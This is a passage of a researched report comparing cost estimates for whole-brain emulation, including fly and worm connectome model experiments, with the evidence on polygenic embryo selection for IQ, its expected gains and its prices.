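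Proofreading's rank, however, depends on the $50 trillion figure, which is scaled up from the Wellcome study's highest estimate and predates PATHFINDER. If PATHFINDER's reported rate holds up, proofreading will cost at most $180 billion, and varying its cost from zero to that maximum changes the programme's total by only half an order of magnitude. Level of detail would then rank first in the second column too. The ranking for the whole programme therefore depends on how often a model must update its chemistry and how well automated proofreading works.

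The ranges mix measured results, such as a program reaching 2% of peak speed, with possibilities, such as a brain needing 204 chemical variables at every synapse, so they are not probabilities. The rows are also not independent, because the labels a scan needs depend on what the model has to represent.

The totals also leave out the research needed to learn how neurons work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests budgets of over $100 million for insect-scale emulation and over $1 billion for a mouse. Even several such projects would cost little compared with $273 billion. Research adds far more uncertainty to the date than to the cost, as the 30-year spread in Sandberg's model suggests.

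### The argument that data is the bottleneck

According to the same summary, the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". On this view, level of detail matters mostly because each added detail is one more thing to measure.

The worm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that computing power is not the only obstacle to brain emulation. Nobody has a faithful model of the worm, and a lack of computing power cannot explain why. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Even at the roadmap's figure for level 5, scaled down by neuron count, the hardware would cost only about $50,000. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes.

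More detailed models make the data shortage worse because they have more parameters to set. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, and that detailed ones often have millions. Zanichelli and colleagues add that many parameter settings often fit recordings of an undisturbed brain equally well. Choosing between those settings takes experiments that stimulate or silence particular neurons, ideally in an animal whose wiring is also known, and such datasets are very rare.

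Money alone may not make it possible to record every neuron in a large brain. The best optical methods record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million data points per second. By Schons's figures, recording every neuron would require 14 billion data points per second in a mouse and 17.2 trillion in a human. The *at a glance* summary estimates that data-gathering capability grows roughly fivefold per decade. At that pace, a complete mouse recording is about 40 years away and a human one about 85.

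But the claim that hardware is not the bottleneck depends on an assumption about the level of detail required. Schons's estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human brain is for the simplest possible neurons. Meeting the roadmap's printed figure for level 5 would take 77 million. If a faithful model needs fast chemistry at every synapse, a human emulation will lack both the data and the hardware it needs.

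Extra detail can also distract from missing data. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* praises the realism of the Blue Brain project's neurons, each with hundreds of compartments, but calls the project "severely lacking" because nobody had a map of the cortex's connections. Making the neurons more detailed raises the cost of computing without supplying that map.

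Carboncopies (2025), the newsletter of a non-profit devoted to brain emulation, disputes that data is the main shortage. It argues that the bottleneck is "no longer data collection alone" and now lies in building working models and checking them. It notes that no validated model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons. But checking a model also takes data, because it must be tested against recordings that its builders did not use to fit it, so the two positions overlap. Each position also suits the interests of the group behind it, since Carboncopies is preparing a competition to test reconstruction methods and the 2025 report's team is seeking funds for data collection.

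### Koene's objection

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who founded Carboncopies, thinks researchers should decide which signals matter and what counts as success before they ask what level of detail is required. Until then, he argued in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, they have no basis for choosing a level. Koene attended the 2007 workshop and said its report did not address system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs.

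His approach is to choose a piece of brain and the signals of interest, then find a function that turns the input signals into the output signals. For a computer chip, those signals would be ones and zeros, and the heat it gives off could be ignored. He cites Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus as evidence that the timing and pattern of spikes are often sufficient.

The boxes have to be small because the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of unknown parameters in each box. A circuit with ten unknown parameters, each with ten plausible values, has 10^10 (10 billion) combinations. If researchers can split the circuit into two boxes with five parameters each, and record the signals passing between them, they have only 2 × 10^5 (200,000) to test. At the 2023 workshop, Koene named this growth in combinations as one of the main problems to overcome, along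 with errors that build up as the parts are joined.

Koene suspects that an emulation will run mostly at one level of detail and use a deeper level only in some places or at some times, though he stressed that this is only a hunch. Simulating the large cascade at every synapse would cost $4.9 trillion in computing, but simulating it at 1% of synapses would cost $49 billion. An estimate that applies the deepest necessary level to the whole brain may therefore be a hundred times too high.

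The required level of detail should be determined by experiment rather than assumed. Cost estimates for each level are still useful, because a funder needs to know what each possible answer would cost. The experimental approach also shifts part of the expense to recording from living tissue, which is needed to find the function of a component treated as a black box. A function fitted to a limited set of signals may fail on others, so the approach works best where researchers can control the inputs and test many of them.

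### Whether the first emulations will need more detail

Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to be more detailed than mature ones. If they are right, the cost uncertainty from level of detail would be greatest for the first project, and would shrink as its builders removed features one at a time and checked whether the emulation's behaviour changed.

Including every biological detail is a safeguard only if the builders can measure those details. Sandberg and Bostrom note that biologically realistic models often have many free parameters. A cascade with 412 reaction rates, most of them guessed, could easily behave less like a real synapse than a simple rule fitted to good recordings. The first emulations may therefore be simple where data is missing, even if their builders would prefer more detail.

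Cost also limits how far a human brain project can start with too much detail and remove it later. At the roadmap's printed totals, moving from level 4 to level 5 as a precaution would raise the hardware cost from $5 billion to $14 trillion. A fruit fly brain has about 140,000 neurons, so scaling by neuron count reduces the cost to about $23 million at level 5 and $23 billion at level 6. A fly project could therefore afford to start at level 5, and a human project could begin with the simplifications that worked in the fly.

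## Experiments that could show which details matter

Researchers can directly test which simplifications work by modeling one circuit at several levels of detail and seeing which versions still behave like the animal. Fruit flies, worms and young zebrafish are the best subjects because researchers can map their wiring, record many of their neurons, and control them.

### Removing one kind of detail at a time

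The basic test has five steps:

1. Build a detailed model of a circuit with known wiring.
2. Fit its unknown parameters to part of the available recordings.
3. Make copies that each leave out one kind of detail, such as branching dendrites or neuromodulators, and refit each copy.
4. Score every copy on data that the fitting did not use: recorded activity, responses to stimulating or silencing chosen neurons, and behaviour in a body.
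5. Compare each copy's loss of accuracy with the variation between repeated trials in the same animal.

Step 3 includes refitting because a copy with point neurons may do just as well once its synaptic strengths change to compensate. Step 5 uses the weaker test of emulation, which allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise.

Removing details one at a time can miss a pair that cover for each other. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, give a formula for the same problem with neurons. If D is the loss of accuracy after a removal, then for two parts i and j of an intact model

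γ = D(neither) + D(both) − D(i) − D(j)

The formula would work equally well for kinds of biological detail. Suppose that removing NMDA receptors from a model lowers its accuracy by 2 percentage points, removing astrocytes lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 20. Then γ is 0 + 20 − 2 − 3 = 15, and a project that tested each detail separately would wrongly discard both.

Mahdavi and colleagues removed neurons from simulated fly circuits without changing the biology of individual neurons, but two of their results apply here. Which neurons a circuit needed depended on the task. Apart from the input and motor neurons that every solution had to keep, their best solutions for two tasks used 11 neurons between them, only three of which were in both. The neurons needed also depended on the permitted error, since some alternative circuits passed at a tolerance of 0.10 but failed at 0.05.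 An experiment can therefore show which details are necessary only for a given task and tolerance.

### Why matching recordings is weak evidence

Suppose neuron C receives input from A and B, with strengths w_A and w_B:

C = w_A × A + w_B × B

If A and B always fire together at the same rate r, then C = (w_A + w_B) × r, and the recordings determine only the sum of the two strengths. If that sum is 10, strengths of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 12 and −2 all fit perfectly, and recording for longer does not help. Silencing B distinguishes the three models, because they then predict responses of 5r, 9r and 12r.

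Unrecorded neurons cause a similar problem, since one of them may drive both A and C and make the two look connected. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* presents a method for estimating the effectome, a map of how strongly each neuron influences the others. The method's estimates remain consistent despite such hidden causes.

Recordings are also too slow to distinguish some levels of detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, calcium imaging, the usual way to record most of a small brain, often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, far too few to time a spike. If a compartmental model and a point-neuron model differ mainly in when their neurons fire, they could score the same on such data. Voltage imaging is fast enough to help, and in larval zebrafish it now approaches tens of thousands of neurons, though only for short periods.

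### A whole fly brain with simple neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how well a model based on wiring and very simple neurons can reproduce sensorimotor processing. They modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. The connectome supplied the strength of each connection, and software predicted from microscope images whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The only free parameter was the effect of a single synapse.

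The main test of the model was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, or mouthpart. Driving the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second activated MN9 in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the same stimulation activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 runs. The simple neurons therefore would not have produced this result without the measured wiring.

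The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the flies extend the proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of those 14 with one false positive.

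Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106 from this screen, 84% did, or about 49 of 58. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to weak salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding. Experiments confirmed that they do so when the fly is offered weak sugar and that, as the model also predicted, strong sugar overrides the effect.

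The model's failures suggest which details it lacked. Every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so an activated inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. The model therefore missed Phantom, a cell type that may work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a cell type called Usnea. Disabling a gene that flies need to make neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules, had the same effect as silencing Usnea, which suggests that Usnea uses them.

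These two errors relate to background activity and neuromodulation. They do not show that dendrites can be left out, because Shiu and colleagues did not compare their model with a version that had branching neurons. The team mostly tested whether a neuron fired or a behaviour occurred, and warns that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong. The model's synapses never change, so it could not have been used to test learning.

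### Which parts of the wiring a model needs

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, came closer to the basic test, although they mostly removed information about wiring. Their model covers the fly's motion-detecting pathways, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Like many real neurons in this region, the model neurons do not spike. Each has a single compartment except CT1, a huge cell that they divided into many compartments because its parts work almost independently.

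The connectome left 734 parameters unknown, including how quickly each type of neuron responds. The team set them by training the network to detect motion in video, without using recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. The typical prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or darkening was known.

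They then withheld parts of the information:

| What the model had | Preference for light or dark | Response to motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained parameters | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random parameters | Accurate | Poor |
| Which neurons connect and whether they excite or inhibit, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Finds the motion-sensitive cells but not their preferred direction |
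| Only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor |

The predictions were also poor when all excitatory cell types shared one set of parameters and all inhibitory types shared another. A scan that recorded wiring but could not tell cell types apart would therefore miss important information, even for a model with very simple neurons.

The same experiment shows that a good task score is weak evidence that a model's neurons behave like the fly's. In some of the 50 trained models, a cell type called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in the real fly, and the average task error was 5.297. In others, it responded to downward motion, with an average error of 5.316, or to no particular direction, with 5.357. Models with the same wiring and average errors within 0.4% of each other therefore predicted opposite preferred directions for T4c. But measuring T4c's preferred direction was enough to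 pick out models that were also right about two of its input neurons, so a few well-chosen recordings can evidently replace many.

Models of small neurons in the fly's visual system don't need spikes or branches for this task. Lappalainen and colleagues left out neuromodulation and electrical synapses, and they tested only one of the many visual tasks a fly performs.

### Fly models with bodies

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest technical account. The company had joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulated body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds.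 A few of the model's output neurons controlled whether the body turned, walked or groomed, and controllers trained on real flies' walking moved the legs.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a body can turn almost any signal into lifelike movement. It argues that tests of an emulation must examine activity inside the brain model as well as success at a task. Eon Systems concedes much of this. It describes the demonstration's visual activity as somewhat "decorative", says that learning and plasticity are largely missing, and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone is sufficient.

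Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* that the objection is sound. They connected the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, to a simulated fly. Signals from the fly's body reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and a trained network converted the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The fly walked realistically. All the learning took place in the trained network, and the team says a random network could have replaced the worm's brain. eLife's reviewers judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

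A model's success at a task can be misleading even when the model has no simulated body. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that a model based only on the fly's wiring could perform several visual tasks, but versions with freely rewired connections were the most accurate.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided most of these problems by training nothing. They modelled 172,433 neurons, including the nerve cord that controls the legs, and kept the neuron parameters from Shiu's model. In nine simulated arenas, the fly had to find 32 sources of odour:

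| Version | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with the same number and sign of connections per neuron | 18% |
| Mushroom body, a learning centre, disabled | 11% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

The measured wiring and sensory feedback clearly matter in this test. But a fixed rule converts the activity of leg neurons into steps, so the test provides little evidence about how the nerve cord produces a gait.

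Before adding the body, the team tested 15 pathways with known functions against criteria written in advance, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The pathway from the giant fibre, which triggers escape, to a muscle's motor neuron failed. It has only 13 chemical synapses, 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, because the connection is largely electrical, through gap junctions. When the team added the equivalent of 104 synapses on each side, the pathway worked. Gap junctions, which most electron microscope scans miss, are therefore essential in at least one fly circuit.

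A simulation could pass a test and still contain an error. Stimulating the steering neuron DNa02 on one side increased activity in the legs on that side, which met the criterion. But in the simulated body, extra activity on one side turned the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

The model also responded to smells unrealistically. An odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and different odours produced nearly the same pattern. The team had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength to bring the figure into a realistic range. The number of synapses was evidently a poor guide to output strength in this class.

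Minnick and colleagues also ran a first test of learning by adding a rule that weakens certain synapses when dopamine is present. The fly began to avoid an odour it had previously approached, but the effect was not specific to what it had smelled until the odour circuit was corrected. This is encouraging for simple learning rules, but it covers one kind of learning, and memories that last for days remain untested. Nobody compared the rule with a model of the underlying chemistry.

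### Signals outside the wiring in worms

The most thorough test of whether wiring predicts the flow of signals was done in the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments by Randi and colleagues, who activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded activity in the rest of the worm's head, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because some travelled outside synapses. Many fast responses depended on the kind of vesicle that releases neuropeptides.

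The result bears on neuromodulators and volume transmission because it shows that neuropeptides in the worm carry messages from one neuron to another, as well as adjusting the brain's overall state. Other researchers have matched 461 pairs of worm neuropeptides and receptors, and a faithful model may need to include many of them.

The extra computing would probably be modest. Even the quicker neuropeptide responses take a noticeable fraction of a second, and the earlier estimate for volume transmission, about $0.4 billion for a human brain, already assumes 100 updates a second. The larger expense is finding out which cells release each molecule and which respond to it.

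### Forecasting activity with and without the wiring

Researchers can also test a detail by checking whether it improves forecasts of neural activity. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds without a connectome, sensory input or any biological model of a neuron, so a good forecast does not show that a model works like the brain.

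Comparing two forecasting programs shows more about which details matter than scoring one. Researchers can give one program only past activity, give the other the connectome as well, and test both on the same later recordings. If the second program does better, the connectome holds information that the past activity lacks. If it does no better, the wiring might be irrelevant, but the past activity might also have revealed the same connections, or the program might be unable to use the connectome. The same comparison could test receptor types or gap junctions.

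The larval zebrafish is well suited to this because recordings cover about 80% of its brain. Standard benchmarks that use both activity and wiring now exist, but researchers were still proofreading the fish's whole-brain connectome in 2025. A narrower study used the known wiring of one circuit, which holds the eyes steady, to accurately predict how its activity changes over time.

The fish could also be used to test whether a model needs glia. In a real fish, astroglia trigger giving up when swimming doesn't move the fish forward. A model without astroglia should keep swimming unless its builders have tuned it to stop. A model tuned this way would fail to match the real fish in a related situation, such as when the experimenter blocks the adenosine that normally suppresses swimming.

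### Cooling, anaesthesia and drugs

Medicine provides indirect evidence about which details matter in human brains. During some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient to about 20°C and stop the circulation, sometimes for half an hour. Electrical activity in the brain can stop completely, yet most patients wake with their memories and personality. General anaesthesia also disrupts brain activity for hours without erasing long-term memory.

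This is strong evidence that an emulation does not need the exact voltages and calcium levels at the moment of scanning, and it supports the roadmap's view that dynamical state is "very unlikely" to matter. It is not evidence against the need to record molecules, because receptors, and probably many of the phosphate groups attached to proteins, survive a short period of cold.

Smaller changes in temperature test how precise the running model must be. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, channel gates move three times faster for every 10°C of warming. A fever that raises the temperature by 2°C speeds them up by

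3^(2/10) ≈ 1.25

or 25%, and most people with such a fever can still talk and recognise their friends. A model might therefore tolerate errors of that size in its channel rates. But warming pushes all the rates in the same direction, whereas errors of measurement would make some channels too fast and others too slow, which could upset the balance between them.

Random noise also has mixed effects. Many synapses in the cortex fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives, so a brain cannot depend on every synapse working every time. The fly model tolerates noise less well. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input at 2 spikes per second, the feeding response fell below their threshold, although the escape pathway kept working at 10 spikes per second. Real flies feed while their brains are active, so the model lacks something that makes the animal robust.

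Drugs show that some chemical details have large effects. Ketamine blocks NMDA receptors and can make people feel detached from their bodies, and tiny doses of LSD alter perception mainly through one type of serotonin receptor. An emulation has to reproduce what these receptors do, but a drug's effect doesn't show how much detail that requires, because a model might reproduce the effect by changing the strength of one group of synapses. Caffeine suggests that the brain can tolerate some chemical changes, since it blocks adenosine receptors and leaves most people much as they were.

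Cells adjust their channels and receptors to compensate for disturbances, and a simplified model may have left out the chemistry that makes these adjustments. If it has, all this evidence that the brain tolerates disturbances is a poor guide to whether the model would.

### The detail-first strategy

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would record activity, map the wiring and label the molecules in the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and flies, then use the combined data to work out which details a faithful emulation needs. Meanwhile, other teams would develop cheaper scanning and better computers for mammal emulation. Successful emulations of small animals would also help justify the much larger cost of emulating a mammal.

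The strategy has no itemised budget. The nearest figure is the earlier one of more than $100 million for an insect-scale emulation. How much of that would go to mapping the wiring depends on the number of animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, a fly with 140,000 neurons would cost $14 million, and ten flies would cost $140 million. A project may need several flies because each animal's activity has to be matched with its own wiring. Skilled people are also scarce, and the report estimates that fewer than 500 worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

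A more serious difficulty is that the fully detailed model does not exist yet. No recording covers 90% of the neurons in any animal fast enough to distinguish single spikes. If the starting model is wrong, removing a detail shows how that detail affects the model, but may show nothing about the brain.

It also makes sense to add details to a simple model until it stops failing. Minnick and colleagues did this with an electrical synapse, without needing a complete inventory of the fly's molecules. However, a modeller who adds whatever fixes the latest failure may get the right behaviour from the wrong mechanism. Testing each addition on a different behaviour would reduce that risk.

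### How much each result would narrow the range

A small example shows which tests would do most to narrow the computing estimate for a human brain. In this example, two details of the model are uncertain. Each neuron may need 300 compartments, or point neurons may be enough. Learning may need only a simple rule, or it may need a large chemical cascade at every synapse, updated every 10 milliseconds or every 0.1 milliseconds. Under the earlier estimates, the least demanding combination requires about 10^17 FLOP/s and the most demanding requires 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

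| Result | Remaining range (FLOP/s) | Width in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^21 | 4.5 |
| Point neurons are enough | 10^17 to 3.5 × 10^21 | 4.5 |
| Compartments are necessary | 3.1 × 10^19 to 3.5 × 10^21 | 2.1 |
| A simple learning rule is enough | 10^17 to 3.1 × 10^19 | 2.5 |
| The slow cascade is necessary | 3.5 × 10^19 to 6.6 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| The fast cascade is necessary | About 3.5 × 10^21 | 0 |

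Showing that point neurons are enough would not narrow the range of computing estimates, because fast chemistry could still require the largest computer. If every answer to each question is equally likely, testing the need for compartments would leave a range averaging 3.3 orders of magnitude, while testing the need for chemistry would leave 0.9. On these figures, the first experiment should compare a learning rule with the chemistry it replaces. None of the fly studies made that comparison, as they mostly concern wiring and simple neurons.

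The possible savings are large compared with the cost of the research. Suppose a funder would otherwise spend about $93 billion on a computer that can simulate 300 compartments and the slow cascade, as a precaution. If a $1 billion machine would be enough, knowing this would save about $92 billion. A $100 million research programme would then be worth funding if it had more than about a 1 in 900 chance of showing that the cheaper machine is enough. However, no funder is about to buy such a computer, and the result would have to hold for people as well as flies.

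There are good reasons to doubt that findings in flies would apply to humans. Many fly neurons are small enough for one voltage to describe them well, whereas a human pyramidal neuron has long dendrites whose branches can respond separately. Much of the fly's wiring follows a standard plan and supports innate behaviour, while an emulated person would have to keep memories that depend on individual synapses.

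Suppose there is an even chance that human cortex needs compartments. Suppose also that point neurons would be good enough for a fly 90% of the time if human cortex needs compartments, and 95% of the time if it doesn't. After a successful fly test, the chance that human cortex needs them is

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49%

The test has hardly changed the odds. A failure would change them more, raising the chance to 67%, because a detail that matters even in a fly's small neurons is likely to matter in larger ones.

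Mouse cortex would be a much better guide to human cortex than the fly brain, since its pyramidal neurons have long, branching dendrites like ours. If point-neuron models of mouse cortex would succeed only 20% of the time when human cortex needs compartments, and 90% of the time when it doesn't, a success would lower the probability that human cortex needs compartments from 50% to 18%. Findings about chemistry may carry over from flies more easily than findings about neuron shape, because flies and mammals share many signalling enzymes, including PKA. A learning rule that worked in flies would still need a test in mice.

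## How genetic enhancement estimates compare

Companies already sell one form of genetic enhancement, called embryo selection. Couples who use IVF often have several embryos to choose from, and a company can rank these by predicted intelligence. Estimates of the benefit differ by at most about a factor of ten, whereas estimates of an emulation's computing cost differ by several orders of magnitude. The cost of more ambitious forms is much harder to estimate.

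### How embryo selection works

The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A couple's embryos then go through five steps:

1. A clinic collects eggs, fertilises them and lets the embryos grow for about five days.
2. An embryologist takes a few cells, often only five to ten according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, from the part of each embryo that will become the placenta.
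3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.
4. A program multiplies the number of copies of each variant by its estimated effect and adds up the results.
5. The clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score to the womb and freezes the rest. If no pregnancy follows, it tries the next highest.

Nothing in this process changes any DNA, so the parents get a child they could have had by chance. The average benefit over picking an embryo at random is

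expected gain = k(n) × σ

Here k(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The other term, σ, is the standard deviation of the score's predictions among siblings, in IQ points.

IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ among unrelated people, its predictions for them have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². The geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that siblings have half as much genetic variance as the population, so

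σ = 15 × √(R²/2)

For a score that explains 10% of the variance, σ is 15 × √0.05, or 3.35 points. With ten embryos, the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or 5.2 points.

### Corrections to the formula

Scores usually predict less well within families than the formula assumes. Kelly, Onuorah and Gilbert (2026), in *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy*, give two main reasons why prediction is weaker within families. The first is that siblings share much of their DNA, which the formula already allows for. The second is that scores also pick up influences that do not act through the child's own genes. For example, a variant that is common among well-educated parents may predict a child's IQ because those parents own more books. All of a couple's embryos would grow up with the same books, so this part of the prediction does not help choose between them.

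The size of this loss depends on how researchers built the score. *Developmental Correlates of Epigenetic and Polygenic Indices of Cognition and Educational Attainment* (2026) compared non-identical twins. Within pairs, the effect of an education-based score on cognition fell by roughly half, which reduces the expected gain by the same proportion. The effect of a score based on cognitive tests fell less.

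Scores developed in people of European ancestry also tend to work less well in people of other ancestries. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are often inherited with variants that do, and these combinations differ between populations. The last column below assumes that the effect is 60% as strong in the family's ancestry group.

| Variance explained among unrelated people | Gain from ten embryos, before losses | With the effect halved within families | With a further loss for ancestry |
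|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5.2 points | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 6.3 points | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Gusev points out that ten is also a generous number of embryos. *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*, a 2026 report from the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, describes a senior statistical geneticist at the testing company Herasight who went through IVF with his wife and had two viable embryos. With two embryos, a score that explains 10% of the variance gives 1.9 points before any losses.

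Some transfers also fail. If each has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, parents with ten embryos will often have a child from their second or third choice. This lowers the average multiplier from 1.54 to 1.12, which cuts the gain by 27%.

### The evidence on predictive power

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation roadmap, also co-wrote an early analysis of embryo selection, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). He and Shulman concluded that the effects of embryo selection over the next 50 years might be "significant (but likely not drastic)", although large effects could accumulate over generations.

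In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos using the polygenic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. For a typical cycle of five embryos, the formula gives the same gain if the score explains about 4% of the variance. They also warned that the outcome for any one child is very uncertain. In large families, the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest.

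If siblings' IQs have a correlation of 0.5 and selecting from ten embryos raises IQ by 5.2 points on average, the child from the selected embryo would score higher than a child from a randomly chosen embryo only about 64% of the time.

Scores have improved since 2019. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) reports the best recent result that does not come from a company selling embryo tests. Lin and Plomin combined a score for intelligence with one for years of schooling and tested the combined score in British twins followed from infancy. It explained 12% of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25 and 15% of the variance in a common factor drawn from tests at many ages, which contains less measurement error.

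At 12% of variance explained, the formula gives a gain of 5.7 points for the best of ten embryos. But Lin and Plomin mostly measured differences between unrelated people, and their combined score gives more weight to education than to intelligence. If the score's effect were half as large within families, the gain would be 2.8 points. Gusev's figures are similar. He reports that the published intelligence score explains 4.9% of the variance after correction for family effects, which would give 3.6 points. He estimates that any score of this kind could explain at most 14%, which would give about 6 points. For comparison, when people retake an IQ test after 30 days, their results change by 8 points on average.

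Companies claim larger gains. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, advertises a difference of 14 IQ points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). According to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026), this is the predicted gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have chosen the lowest, so it is fairer to compare the highest with an average embryo. Nucleus's technical paper gives about 7 points for that comparison.

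Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, and the formula does convert 19% to 7.1 points. This can be consistent with Gusev's ceiling of 14% because Nucleus adjusted its figure for the unreliability of the short reasoning test it used. If 60% of the variance in test results reflects lasting ability, 19% of the variance in ability is 11% of the variance in results, which is below the ceiling. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability rather than one test result, but it makes the claim depend on how reliable the test is.

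An advertising watchdog, the National Advertising Division, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine calls polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" and advises against using it in clinics.

The evidence also has a more basic gap, because every test of these scores so far has used people born without embryo selection. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026), which examined a breast cancer score, notes that such scores have not been fully tested in embryos. The oldest children known to have come from this kind of screening are just over five, according to City News Service's *Super babies?*, so their adult IQ cannot yet be measured.

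### What an expected IQ point costs

Nucleus charges $8,999 to analyse up to 20 embryos, according to To Vima's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025). A patient interviewed in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid about $10,000. Herasight charges more, at $25,000 per batch of embryos for a test covering autism and schizophrenia, according to Vesti.bg. City News Service puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000.

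The cost of a point depends on whether the couple would have used IVF anyway. If so, they pay extra only for the test. Otherwise they must also pay for IVF, for which the next table uses a cost of $15,000 to $30,000 per American cycle, including drugs.

The table uses gains of 1.6 to 7.1 points. The 1.6-point gain is for five embryos, a score that explains 5% of the variance after correction for family effects, and a 50% chance that each transfer succeeds. The 7.1-point gain is implied by Nucleus's own figures for ten embryos, if the first transfer succeeds. The last column gives the ratio of highest to lowest cost as a power of ten, as in the earlier ranking of emulation uncertainties.

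| What the couple pays for | Price | Cost per expected point | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test only | $9,000 to $10,000 | $1,300 to $6,300 | 0.7 |
| IVF and the test | $24,000 to $40,000 | $3,400 to $25,000 | 0.9 |
| A full cycle at City News Service's prices | $50,000 to $200,000 | $7,000 to $125,000 | 1.2 |

The range is wider for families whose ancestry makes the score less accurate. If the score is 60% as effective, the gain falls from 1.6 points to about 1, and the test alone costs around $10,000 per point. These prices also exclude IVF's physical toll on the woman.

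### Why the range is narrow

The expected gain rises slowly with both the variance the score explains and the number of embryos. It is proportional to the square root of the variance explained, so a score that explains 15% gives only 73% more gain than one that explains 5%. The number of embryos has even less effect. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten raises the multiplier from 1.54 to 3.24, which only about doubles the gain.

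There is also a limit to how good a score can become. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common variants could explain over a third of the variance in IQ, which would give a gain of 9 points when selecting among ten embryos. Nucleus claims on its subway posters that IQ is 50% genetic. If that were true, and the effects of different genes added up, a perfect score would give 11.5 points. Pessimistic and optimistic estimates for embryo selection therefore range from roughly 1 to 12 points.

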